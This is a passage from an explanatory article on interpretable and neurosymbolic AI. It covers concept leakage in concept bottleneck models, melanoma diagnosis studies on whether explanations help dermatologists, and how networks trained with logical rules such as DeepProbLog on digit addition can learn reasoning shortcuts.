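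| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 40 labelled parts for 158 object classes, and a model given the true parts identifies only about 12 percent of the images. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as accuracy above the best achievable from the true concepts. By that measure, the soft models gained roughly 60 percentage points from information that the part names do not cover. Their concept accuracy was 98 or 99 percent, so a developer who checked only the concepts and the final answers would not have noticed the leakage.

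Hard concepts can also leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by dividing digit images along random planes. Using 100 of these, a model correctly classified digits as odd or even 92.4 percent of the time with soft scores and 78.3 percent of the time with hard ones. The hundred yes-or-no values together form a code for the image, even though each conveys little.

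Another approach is to penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this and gives *f* a more flexible form to improve concept detection. It reports the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the methods it compares, but it does not eliminate leakage.

Developers can also add a side channel, an explicit route that carries unnamed information from the image to *f*. This restores accuracy when concepts are missing. But Koh and colleagues pointed out that the side channel may contain its own version of a concept, which can still influence *f* after someone overwrites the named score. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the loss of both interpretability and effective correction as a drawback of this design.

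Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this drawback is avoidable. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He considers leakage benign if the extra information fills the gap left by the missing concepts and stays separate from the part that a user corrects. To encourage this, he adds a training term that penalizes wrong decisions made with all the true concepts filled in.

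He tested the idea on birds with only 22 concepts. A model that used 500 unnamed values alongside these concepts identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without leakage, and it improved further when concepts were corrected. The two models also weighed the concepts similarly, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species. That is about as many as two non-leaky models shared when trained from different starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

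This is good evidence that corrections can still work despite leakage. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small influences can outweigh five large ones, and the 26-point gain came from unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful. That may be enough for a birdwatcher, but a lender that must give its reasons for refusing someone cannot leave out the unnamed ones.

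### Concepts named by pretrained models

Human labels are expensive, especially when only specialists can provide them. Many newer systems therefore use a pretrained vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase. In a typical "label-free" design, a language model proposes the concepts, CLIP scores every training image against them, and a small layer learns to reproduce those scores. Marra and colleagues caution that such systems may inherit mistaken meanings from the pretrained model. This risk is related to reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these shortcuts can arise when nobody labels the concepts directly.

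Park tested how much the meaning of the concepts matters to such a model by shuffling the concept scores among the training images, so that a picture of a whale might receive the scores of a bicycle, and retraining. A model that relies on meaning should then fall to chance, which is 1 percent on this set of 100 classes. Models with hard concepts did, but the label-free model still reached 65.3 percent, about the same as with the proper scores. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that its concepts are meaningful, though the test doesn't prove that they are meaningless when the scores are in order.

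An experiment with corrected concepts supports the same conclusion. On a simpler set of ten classes, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7 to 77.8 percent, while the hard-concept models improved. Some of the drop may come from the method of correction, since Park had to replace each continuous score with an average. The "true" values also came from CLIP, so the experiment did not compare the concepts with human judgement.

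Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how meaningless concepts can support accurate decisions. Suppose a network summarizes an image in two numbers, *a* and *b*, and someone names 2*a* + *b* "yellow belly" and *a* − *b* "black crown". If an image scores 7 and 2, then *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The decision model therefore still has all the information in the original numbers, even though neither score measures bellies or crowns. Real networks use hundreds of numbers or more, but these tend to vary together in a limited number of ways, so a modest number of random mixtures can be enough for accurate decisions.

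Schmalwasser and colleagues also identify two ways in which honest attempts to name concepts go wrong. Some developers learn a concept from a separate, well-labelled image collection, where it may look different than it does in the task's own images. If a simple classifier can easily tell the two collections apart, that is a warning sign. Others rely on labels from a vision-language model, which can make systematic mistakes. Random errors tend to cancel out over many images, but if the model always applies the labels "sky" and "clouds" together, the bottleneck will learn a single mixed concept under two names.

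Researchers do not yet agree on how to check concepts that a system has discovered by itself. Alshami and colleagues applied two measures of whether each concept has a single meaning. All the systems scored as highly ambiguous on the first measure, which uses a vision-language model's descriptions of the relevant image regions. Most concepts scored as having one meaning on the second, which compares the regions visually, and this result is consistent with earlier user studies. A concept with one consistent meaning may still have the wrong name.

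Labelling fewer images by hand may be a safer way to reduce the work than replacing human labels altogether. When Park removed half of the bird concept labels at random, his model's accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 70.8 percent. With 70 percent of the labels removed, it fell to 65.6 percent.

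## Melanoma diagnosis: do explanations in medical terms make doctors more accurate?

To learn whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give professionals cases with known answers and compare advice with and without an explanation. The earlier experiments didn't do this, since a program supplied the corrections in the bird experiments and the volunteers who read loan trees made no loan decisions. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) did so in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists. The clinicians had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles called nevi.

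### From skin features to a diagnosis

The researchers compiled an ontology of features that dermatologists look for. Melanoma features include "grey patterns" and black dots at the edge of the lesion, and nevus features include a single pattern in a single colour. Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 magnified photographs. A network learned to predict the features, and a rule diagnosed melanoma if the network detected at least two melanoma features, and nevus otherwise. The system is therefore a concept bottleneck model with a very short rule at the end, similar to a checklist dermatologists already use.

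Training also pushed the network to look in the right places. It minimized

feature error + 10 · region error

where the region error compares the area that a dermatologist outlined for a feature with the area that most influenced the network, according to a saliency map:

region error = 1 − 2 · overlap / (outlined area + network's area)

If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the error is 0.5. It falls to 0 when they coincide.

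The system had a balanced accuracy of 81 percent, about the same as an ordinary network's 80 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi identified correctly, so a doctor who called every lesion a nevus would score 50 percent.

With each diagnosis, the system could display the features it had found, outline them on the photograph and indicate whether the evidence was strong. This explanation is more faithful for melanomas than for nevi, because the rule diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features and a nevus otherwise. The rule doesn't use the nevus features that the system displays.

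### Separating the advice from the explanation

Each clinician diagnosed the same set of 15 photographs three times, at least two weeks apart. The set contained seven melanomas, seven nevi and one repeat. The clinicians worked alone in the first phase, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. The researchers did not tell them that the photographs were the same.

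| Phase | Balanced accuracy | Confidence (1–10) | Trust in the advice (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 66.2% | – | – |
| With advice | 72.3% | 7.52 | 6.72 |
| With explained advice | 73.2% | 7.78 | 6.95 |

The advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 6.1 percentage points, and the explanation added only another 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.34). Between the second and third phases, 52 clinicians improved, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

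Confidence and trust both rose, and the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12 percent in confidence and 18 percent in trust, but the averages in the table, which combine their figures for certain and uncertain predictions, rose by only about a quarter of a point. The larger numbers probably come from averaging the percentage change in each case, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as plus 100 percent but a fall from 4 to 2 as only minus 50 percent.

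Everyone completed the phases in the same order, so practice could explain part of either gain in accuracy. A second group that received plain advice twice would have shown how much doctors improve just by repeating the task.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Doctors who trust a system more do not necessarily get better at judging when to rely on it. Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 lesions with a system that classifies 80 of them correctly, then judges 100 similar lesions after the hospital adds explanations.

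| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (80 cases) | Correct: 60 before, 66 after | Mistaken: 20 before, 14 after |
| Advice wrong (20 cases) | Mistaken: 10 before, 16 after | Correct: 10 before, 4 after |

She now follows the advice in 82 cases instead of 70, so her trust has risen. But she is still correct in 70 cases, because she accepts six more wrong answers as well as six more correct ones.

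The real study's published averages give a rough version of this table. Doctors agreed with the system in 77.1 percent of cases with plain advice and 79.5 percent with explanations. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it in 63 percent of cases with plain advice and 67.9 percent with explanations. If the system was right in 810 of every 1,000 cases, explanations led doctors to agree with about 15 more right diagnoses and 9 more wrong ones, a net gain of 6. The increase in overall agreement was statistically clear, but the increase for wrong advice was not.

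The doctors' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the system than on how certain it was. Across both phases with advice, trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. Average trust was 6.95 when the system was certain and 6.96 when it was not, even though the explanations indicated when the evidence was weak. A doctor who trusts advice mainly because it matches her own opinion gains little from it when she is wrong.

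Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined such disagreements in ten datasets, including the melanoma study. When correct advice contradicted people's first judgement, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time. When wrong advice contradicted them, they rejected it 80 percent of the time. Berger and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a person with advice as

p·a + p·(1 − a)·(1 − F) + (1 − p)·a·H

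Here *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the system's. *H* is the share of correct opposing advice that the person adopts, and *F* is the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts. The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and adopts correct advice.

With the melanoma figures (*p* = 0.66, *a* = 0.81) and the average rates (*H* = 0.34, *F* = 0.20), the formula gives an accuracy of 73 percent, close to what the doctors achieved. If explanations raised *H* to 0.6 and left *F* unchanged, accuracy would reach 80 percent. If they only made doctors more likely to follow any advice, raising both rates by 0.1, accuracy would still rise by 1.5 points, because this system is right more often than the doctors. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people have learned to tell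 good advice from bad. In the datasets that included explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of people getting better at this.

One proposed alternative is to keep the judgements separate. A doctor and the system each diagnose the case independently, and a second doctor decides if they disagree. On the melanoma data, this procedure was 3 points more accurate than giving doctors the system's advice, whereas explanations brought no improvement. However, across the ten datasets, between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person, who caught fewer of the system's mistakes than people given its advice did. The result comes from recombining existing judgements, not from a new trial in a clinic.

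### A later study with a better result

The melanoma group did find a gain from explanations in its next study. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 photographs with AI advice alone and again, at least two weeks later, with AI advice and explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent (P = 0.013), equivalent to each doctor correctly diagnosing a little under half a photograph more.

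The researchers offer several possible reasons for the difference from 2024. The doctors only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The system displayed only its most confident explanation, which was easier to take in and more likely to be correct. The system was also more accurate, at 86.5 percent on the group's own test images. However, with a more accurate system, agreeing with it more often would raise the doctors' accuracy whether or not they had become more discerning.

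Doctors again always saw the explanations second, so practice could have caused the improvement. Most took part online, while 25 worked on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device. The on-site group's accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent, but with so few doctors the change was not statistically significant. The two studies are compatible with either a small benefit from explanations or none.

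Eye tracking showed that the doctors' eyes rested on more points per case when they had explanations. The average rose from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the system, and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. Some of this increase may come from having more to look at on the screen.

To make the system more accurate on new images, the researchers had added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could be trained on photographs without labelled features. The named features therefore no longer determine the diagnosis. The network could correctly detect "grey patterns" but classify the lesion as a melanoma for some other reason. This version produced the better result with doctors, but its diagnoses are harder to trace than those of the version with the two-feature rule.

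The same group has since applied the approach to prostate cancer in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025). It also plans follow-up studies of melanoma diagnosis in real clinics, according to the industry portal Gesundheitsindustrie BW. The clinic studies matter because half the lesions in both reader studies were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign, and because the doctors in the reader studies had no access to patients' histories.

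### Other evidence from medicine

Results elsewhere in medicine are similar. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with AI advice, and 88.5 percent with both the advice and a saliency map. As in the 2024 melanoma study, the gain from advice was statistically significant, but the further gain from the explanation was not.

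The largest recent experiment on skin disease suggests that the effect depends on who reads the explanation. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that every type of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the system. Explanations written by a language model raised their confidence even when the system was wrong. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

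Studies disagree on whether experience affects how much clinicians gain from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in examining lesions under magnification gained most, but the 2025 study found no link between years of experience and benefit. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes work by Gaube and colleagues in which the least experienced clinicians benefited most. It also cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations of the features in a particular image than with explanations based on typical examples.

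Explanations give clinicians limited protection against bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

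*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 370 experimental results by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The 2024 melanoma study fits this pattern, since doctors with explained advice reached 73.2 percent and the system alone reached 81. Explanations would have to close much of that gap to support the claim that they let doctors and systems combine their strengths.

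### Whether people read explanations, and what they learn from them

An explanation cannot help someone who does not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion.

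In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside the explanation, and 87 percent of those who received it missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of all cases. Accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent between first and final choices, but this average includes people who saw no explanation, so the gain mainly reflects the advice.

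The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest task, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. People spent almost twice as long on their final choice when the system disagreed with them. In these cases, the dermatologists' eyes also rested on more points, so designers might do best to save detailed explanations for disagreements.

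In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) got a much better result with answers to search questions. Twenty-one crowd workers compared pairs of answers, one of which the researchers had deliberately made worse. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

The explanations in the search study gave direct evidence of quality. For example, good answers came with supporting passages, while some bad ones carried a notice that they had no traceable source. All the explanations were truthful by design, but a melanoma system cannot detect its own mistakes in this way. If the network wrongly detects grey patterns, its explanation will list them as a reason for the diagnosis, and the doctor has to notice that they are not there. Even in the search study, workers failed to prefer the better answer in 45 percent of comparisons.

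### Proofs, ontologies and the shortage of trials

Symbolic systems can give more exact explanations than a list of features, by showing which statements lead to a conclusion or what is missing. *In the Heart of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, tested whether such explanations help people understand why a conclusion does not follow from an ontology. For example, if an ontology lists only vegetarian ingredients for a pizza Margherita but does not state that it has no others, it does not follow that the pizza is vegetarian.

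Researchers randomly assigned 63 computer science students to three groups. One saw no explanation, another saw a counterexample, such as a Margherita with an extra ingredient, and the third saw statements that would make the conclusion follow if added. The groups' average scores were 21.2, 21.5 and 20.8 out of 24, with no statistically significant difference (P = 0.73). This is weak evidence that the explanations are useless, because even students without help got nearly all the questions right, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 158 participants. In another experiment, with 95 people, they found no clear sign that background knowledge of a subject made proofs about it easier to follow.

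Very few controlled trials have tested neurosymbolic or knowledge-graph explanations on people making decisions. Scaraggi and colleagues call collaboration between people and neurosymbolic systems "underexplored". The two melanoma studies come close, because their explanations use an ontology and their lesions have confirmed diagnoses, but neither varied the order of the phases. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested a dosing system with eight clinicians and 40 patient records, and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

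Many developers do not measure doctors' decisions. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) relied on three dermatologists, who each rated six reports. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions. Ratings are a poor substitute for such tests because people can feel that they understand a system and still follow its mistakes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), written explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26.

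### Auditing and debugging

Defenders of explanations can reply that explanations have uses beyond helping a doctor with one patient. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* notes that developers originally wanted them mainly for checking and debugging their own models. An auditor can study thousands of cases without time pressure, and a single fault she finds may affect every later patient.

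In the 2024 melanoma study, one of the dermatologists who labelled the photographs described most of the nevi as a "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The labellers already knew each diagnosis, so this label partly restates the answer instead of describing a visible feature. The network learned to use the label as its most common explanation for nevi, and many of the doctors disagreed with it. A developer can find this flaw in the labels by reading the explanations, but not from the system's accuracy score.

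Saliency maps also suggested that the ordinary network relied more on the skin around a lesion than the explainable network did. For the ordinary network, the average influence of a pixel inside the lesion was 4.1 times that of a pixel outside it. For the explainable network, the ratio was 35.9. The surrounding skin may contain rulers or surgical ink, which can mislead a network, so this difference could matter in a new hospital even though the two networks were almost equally accurate. However, training rewarded the explainable network for producing maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines, so this comparison favours it.

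People who maintain ontologies also seem to value explanations. Borgwardt and colleagues describe interviews with 18 users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, who had to add missing conclusions. Sixteen preferred suggestions of what to add over no help. But these interviews again measured preference, and *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* cites work in which explanations were ineffective at revealing misleading cues a model had learned.

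Researchers could directly test the claim about auditing by planting known faults in a system and counting how many of those faults auditors find with and without explanations. For the 2025 melanoma system, auditors would also have to check whether the named features affect the diagnosis, for example by editing the grey patterns out of a photograph and running the system on the edited version.

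## Adding handwritten digits: how logic trains a network and how the network evades it

The melanoma network could name skin features only because dermatologists had marked them on thousands of photographs. For many concepts, nobody has collected such labels, so neurosymbolic researchers try to use a rule instead. If the rule states how the concepts determine an answer, a network may be able to learn the concepts from recorded answers alone.

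The standard test of this idea uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The system receives two images, say a 3 and a 5, and their sum, 8. Its programmers supply the rule of addition but not the digit each image shows. The digits are the concepts, the sum is the label, and addition is the prior knowledge.

### From digits to sums and back

DeepProbLog, a programming language first described in *DeepProbLog* (2018), needs only two lines to add two handwritten digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) explains the program in detail. The first line connects the word "digit" to a neural network. Given an image, the network outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second line is the rule that two images add up to Z if Z is the sum of the digits they show.

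The network is rarely certain, so a sum can usually come about in several ways. Two images can't show both 0 and 1 and also 1 and 0, so the probability of a sum is the total over all pairs of digits that might produce it. For each pair, DeepProbLog multiplies the probability of the pair by the probability of the sum given that pair, which the rule of addition sets to either 1 or 0. This gives

p(y | x) = Σ_c 1[c and y satisfy K] · p(c | x)

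where *x* is the pair of images, *y* the sum, *c* a possible pair of digits and K the prior knowledge. The bracket equals 1 if the digits and the sum agree with the rule, and 0 if they don't. Some rules allow several labels for the same concepts, in which case the total has to be rescaled, but two digits have only one sum.

Manhaeve and colleagues give an example with two images, a 0 and a 1, whose sum is known to be 1. The network gives the first image a 0.8 probability of being 0 and 0.1 of being 1. It gives the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. The remaining probability belongs to larger digits, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. The reading "0 and 1" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "1 and 0" has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Adding the two gives the correct sum a probability of 0.50.

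Training adjusts the network to raise that number, by minimizing the loss L = −log P, where P is the probability of the known sum. For each weight θ in the network, the chain rule of calculus gives

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P · Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ · ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where pᵢ are the digit probabilities. The last factor, the effect of a weight on those probabilities, is the same as in any neural network. The middle factor comes from the rule. For the first image, P = 0.6 · p(0) + 0.2 · p(1), so raising the probability of 0 helps three times as much as raising the probability of 1 by the same amount. Raising the probability of 7 doesn't help at all.

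The effect is much like labelling the first image "almost certainly a 0". Given that the sum is 1, the first image is a 0 with probability 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96 and a 1 with probability 0.04. Training pushes the network's 0.8 towards 0.96 and its 0.1 towards 0.04. Some sums are more informative than others. A sum of 0 or 18 has only one possible pair of digits, whereas ten pairs add up to 9.

The program can also learn from data that contains mistakes. In another version, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18 and added a rule for such errors, so the system could learn the share of wrong sums along with the digits.

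### What the rule adds to accuracy

A network without the rule has to treat the 19 possible sums as unrelated categories and learn from examples that 2 and 7 belong in the same category as 4 and 5. Manhaeve and colleagues report significantly better performance with the rule. Their digit network also works on longer numbers without further training. To add two-digit numbers, a plain network would need 199 categories, while the hybrid would still need to recognize only ten digits.

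Marra and colleagues cite a similar result from another system that trained its neural and symbolic parts together. That system did better than purely neural systems when the test moved from shorter to longer digit sequences, or from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

These results support the claim that prior knowledge improves accuracy, but only under ideal conditions. The rule of addition is complete and has no exceptions, which is true of few rules about loans or skin lesions. The comparison also gives the hybrid information that the ordinary network lacks. A harder test would compare the hybrid with an ordinary network that had learned from a few labelled digits and passed its answers to a calculator. Digits are easy to label, so the hybrid's advantage might be small in that test. It should matter more where labelling the concepts requires a specialist.

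### Rules as training penalties

The semantic loss is a training penalty, like the one for breaking the bank's debt limit. It measures how much probability the network gives to concepts that fit the rule and the known label:

SL = −log Σ_c 1[c and y satisfy K] · p(c | x)

For the images of 0 and 1, this is −log 0.50, or 0.69. It falls to zero when all the probability is on valid pairs. DeepProbLog minimizes the same quantity for addition, but the two designs predict the sum differently. With the semantic loss, the network has a separate output for the sum, and training adds the penalty to the error in that output. The trained network then predicts the sum directly, without using the rule. This saves time and memory, but the network might classify a new pair of images as 4 and 5 and still give their sum as 8. DeepProbLog applies the rule during prediction too, so if its network assigns all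 the probability to a 4 and a 5, the only sum it can output is 9.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. In the usual version, "A and B" is true to the degree *ab*, and "A or B" to the degree *a* + *b* − *ab*. The statement "the images show 0 and 1, or 1 and 0" is then true to the degree 0.48 + 0.02 − 0.0096, or about 0.49, and the penalty is 1 minus that. The true probability is 0.50, because the two readings can't both be true, but the formula for "or" subtracts 0.0096 as if they could.

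Other versions of fuzzy logic give different results. If "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, the same statement is true to the degree 0.6. A third version, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, gives 0.4. Takemura and Inoue (2026) explain in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that the choice affects what the network learns. When "and" takes the smaller value, only that value receives a training signal. Here, that is the 0.6 for the second image, so the network learns nothing from the first.

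Even the wording of a rule can matter. If A is true to the degree 0.8, "A and A" is true only to 0.64 under the usual version, although the two statements mean the same thing. Logic Tensor Networks use the rule when making a decision, but in their 2026 survey of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues warn that the output may be inconsistent if the most probable concepts already break the rule.

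Abductive learning starts from the known sum and looks for the pair of digits closest to the network's guess that gives that sum. It then trains the network on that pair as if it were a label. If the network guesses 4 and 4 but the sum is 9, changing either digit to 5 gives the right sum, so the method needs some way to choose between the two corrections. Because the reasoning happens before the training step, any solver can do it. Marra and colleagues cite abductive learning as evidence against the common belief that the symbolic component must be differentiable, meaning that a training signal can be passed back through it using calculus.

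### The cost of exact reasoning

The computation needed to check every combination of concepts grows quickly with the number of images. Two images have 100 possible pairs of digits, but two ten-digit numbers involve 20 images and 10²⁰ combinations. In general, the calculation is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and no known method for this is fast in every case.

Many rules have a structure that makes the calculation easier. For long addition, a program can work column by column, because one column affects the next only through the carried 1. Each column then has at most 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, with or without a carry), so ten columns have at most 2,000. DeepProbLog tries to reduce the calculation in a similar way by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it also uses to compute the training signal. For rules with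 less structure, the circuit can grow exponentially.

Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, measured how much computation DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS need. Scallop can reduce computation by keeping only the most probable ways of reaching an answer, and DomiKnowS treats rules as constraints in an optimization problem. Each system learned to add digits and to answer "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about simple drawings.

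| System | Training time per example, digit sums | Training time per example, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 5.8 ms | 755.1 ms |
| Scallop | 6.5 ms | 13.2 ms |
| DomiKnowS | 37.7 ms | 81.0 ms |

DeepProbLog trained fastest on digits but took 57 times as long as Scallop on shapes, where it had to process the colour and shape of every object and the relation between every pair. Part of the difference in speed comes from the software rather than the method. Scallop is written in Rust, a fast programming language, and DomiKnowS is slow on digits partly because it loads its whole data graph into memory.

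Marra and colleagues argue that neurosymbolic systems can scale. Instead of listing every combination, a program can sample them, stop early with guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability, or use a second network that has learned to imitate the exact calculation. Researchers have used approximations to train a protein-design system on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids. But an approximate answer may be less accurate or come with weaker guarantees, so a developer who chose a neurosymbolic system for its guarantees has to check which ones still hold.

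### Sixty ways to get the sums right

A network can learn to give the right sums without learning to read the digits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions p(C | X) that meets two conditions:

L(p) = the highest score possible in training, and p(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

Here L is the training score, which rises with the probability given to the correct labels, and p*(G | X) stands for the true concepts. Because the score is already at its maximum, further training does not push the network to change. Unlike concept leakage, a shortcut gives the concept itself the wrong meaning.

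The 2026 survey gives an example with only two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Let f(d) be the digit the network outputs for an image of the digit d. Training requires f(4) + f(5) = 9, which has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and f(3) + f(2) = 5, which has six. The two sums share no digits, so any solution of one can be combined with any solution of the other, giving 10 × 6 = 60 mappings, of which only one is right.

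For example, the network might read 4 + 5 as 5 + 4 and 3 + 2 as 1 + 4, and both sums would still be correct. A million more photographs of the same two sums would not rule out any of the 60 mappings.

Adding a different sum, 3 + 4 = 7, does help because it connects the two requirements. Once f(3) is chosen, f(2) must be 5 − f(3), f(4) must be 7 − f(3), and f(5) must be 2 + f(3). f(3) can be any digit from 0 to 5, so six mappings remain. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 forces f(2) to be 2, which leaves only the correct mapping.

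The same count works for any rule:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data] − 1

Here *g* is a combination of true concepts, α is a mapping from true concepts to predicted ones, and β is the rule that turns concepts into a label. The sum counts every mapping that leaves all the labels unchanged, and the −1 removes the correct one. The formula covers only deterministic mappings, in which the same true concepts always produce the same predicted ones.

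A network could also hedge between several mappings. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, this adds no new danger if the count is zero, meaning that only the correct mapping gives the right labels. Mixing concepts that lead to different labels lowers the probability of the right label, so a hedge can achieve a perfect score only by combining mappings that each give the right labels, and here there is only one. This proof assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that training reaches the best possible score.

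### What determines whether a network learns the right concepts

The number of shortcuts depends on the data, the rule, the training loss and the range of mappings the network can learn. Changing any of these can remove shortcuts.

Each new combination of concepts in the data is another test that a mapping must pass. Pairs of identical digits are especially useful. If two 7s must add up to 14, and the same network reads both images separately, it has to read each as 7. The full version of the digit task includes every such pair, so a network of this kind has no shortcuts. This helps explain why the standard demonstration of DeepProbLog works so well, and why its success may not carry over to tasks with less complete data.

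The survey also describes a proof by Wang and colleagues about finite datasets. If repeating one digit gives a different label for each digit, as it does here (3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different sums), the error in reading digits is at most on the order of the label error raised to the power 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of images. For pairs, this is a square root, so cutting the label error by a factor of 100 lowers the bound on the digit error only about tenfold.

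A more demanding rule can also remove shortcuts. If the network must give the product of the two digits as well as their sum, four of the 60 mappings remain in the example with two training sums, because neither result changes if 4 and 5 trade places, or if 2 and 3 do. The survey by Marconato and colleagues wrongly states that this rule removes every shortcut in the example. If the network must instead determine whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 mappings remain. Only the correct mapping passes all three tests.

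Changing the loss can stop the network from giving different digits the same name. A developer can require a second network to redraw each image from the predicted digit, which is impossible if the first network reads both 2 and 5 as 4. In the example with two sums, this reduces the number of mappings from 60 to 36, but the network can still swap the names of digits.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, demonstrated the problem with three bits and a label for whether the number of 1s is odd. Each label fits four of the eight possible combinations. If the network reads all three bits together, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings always give the right label. Requiring the network to reconstruct the input reduces this to 4! × 4! = 576. The network they trained learned a shortcut with and without that requirement.

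Labelling some of the concepts reduces the number of mappings much further. With labels for three of the four combinations behind each answer, 16 mappings remain, or one if the network must also redraw the input. But that means labelling six of the eight possible combinations, which is most of the labelling that the rule was meant to avoid.

Restricting the network can take much less effort. If it must read each bit separately and in the same way, only the correct mapping gives the right answers in the three-bit task. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would turn three 0s into three 1s and change the answer from even to odd. With two bits, the same restriction still allows one shortcut, because flipping both bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd. A small change to the task can therefore determine whether the network has to learn the right concepts.

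### Checking a task before training

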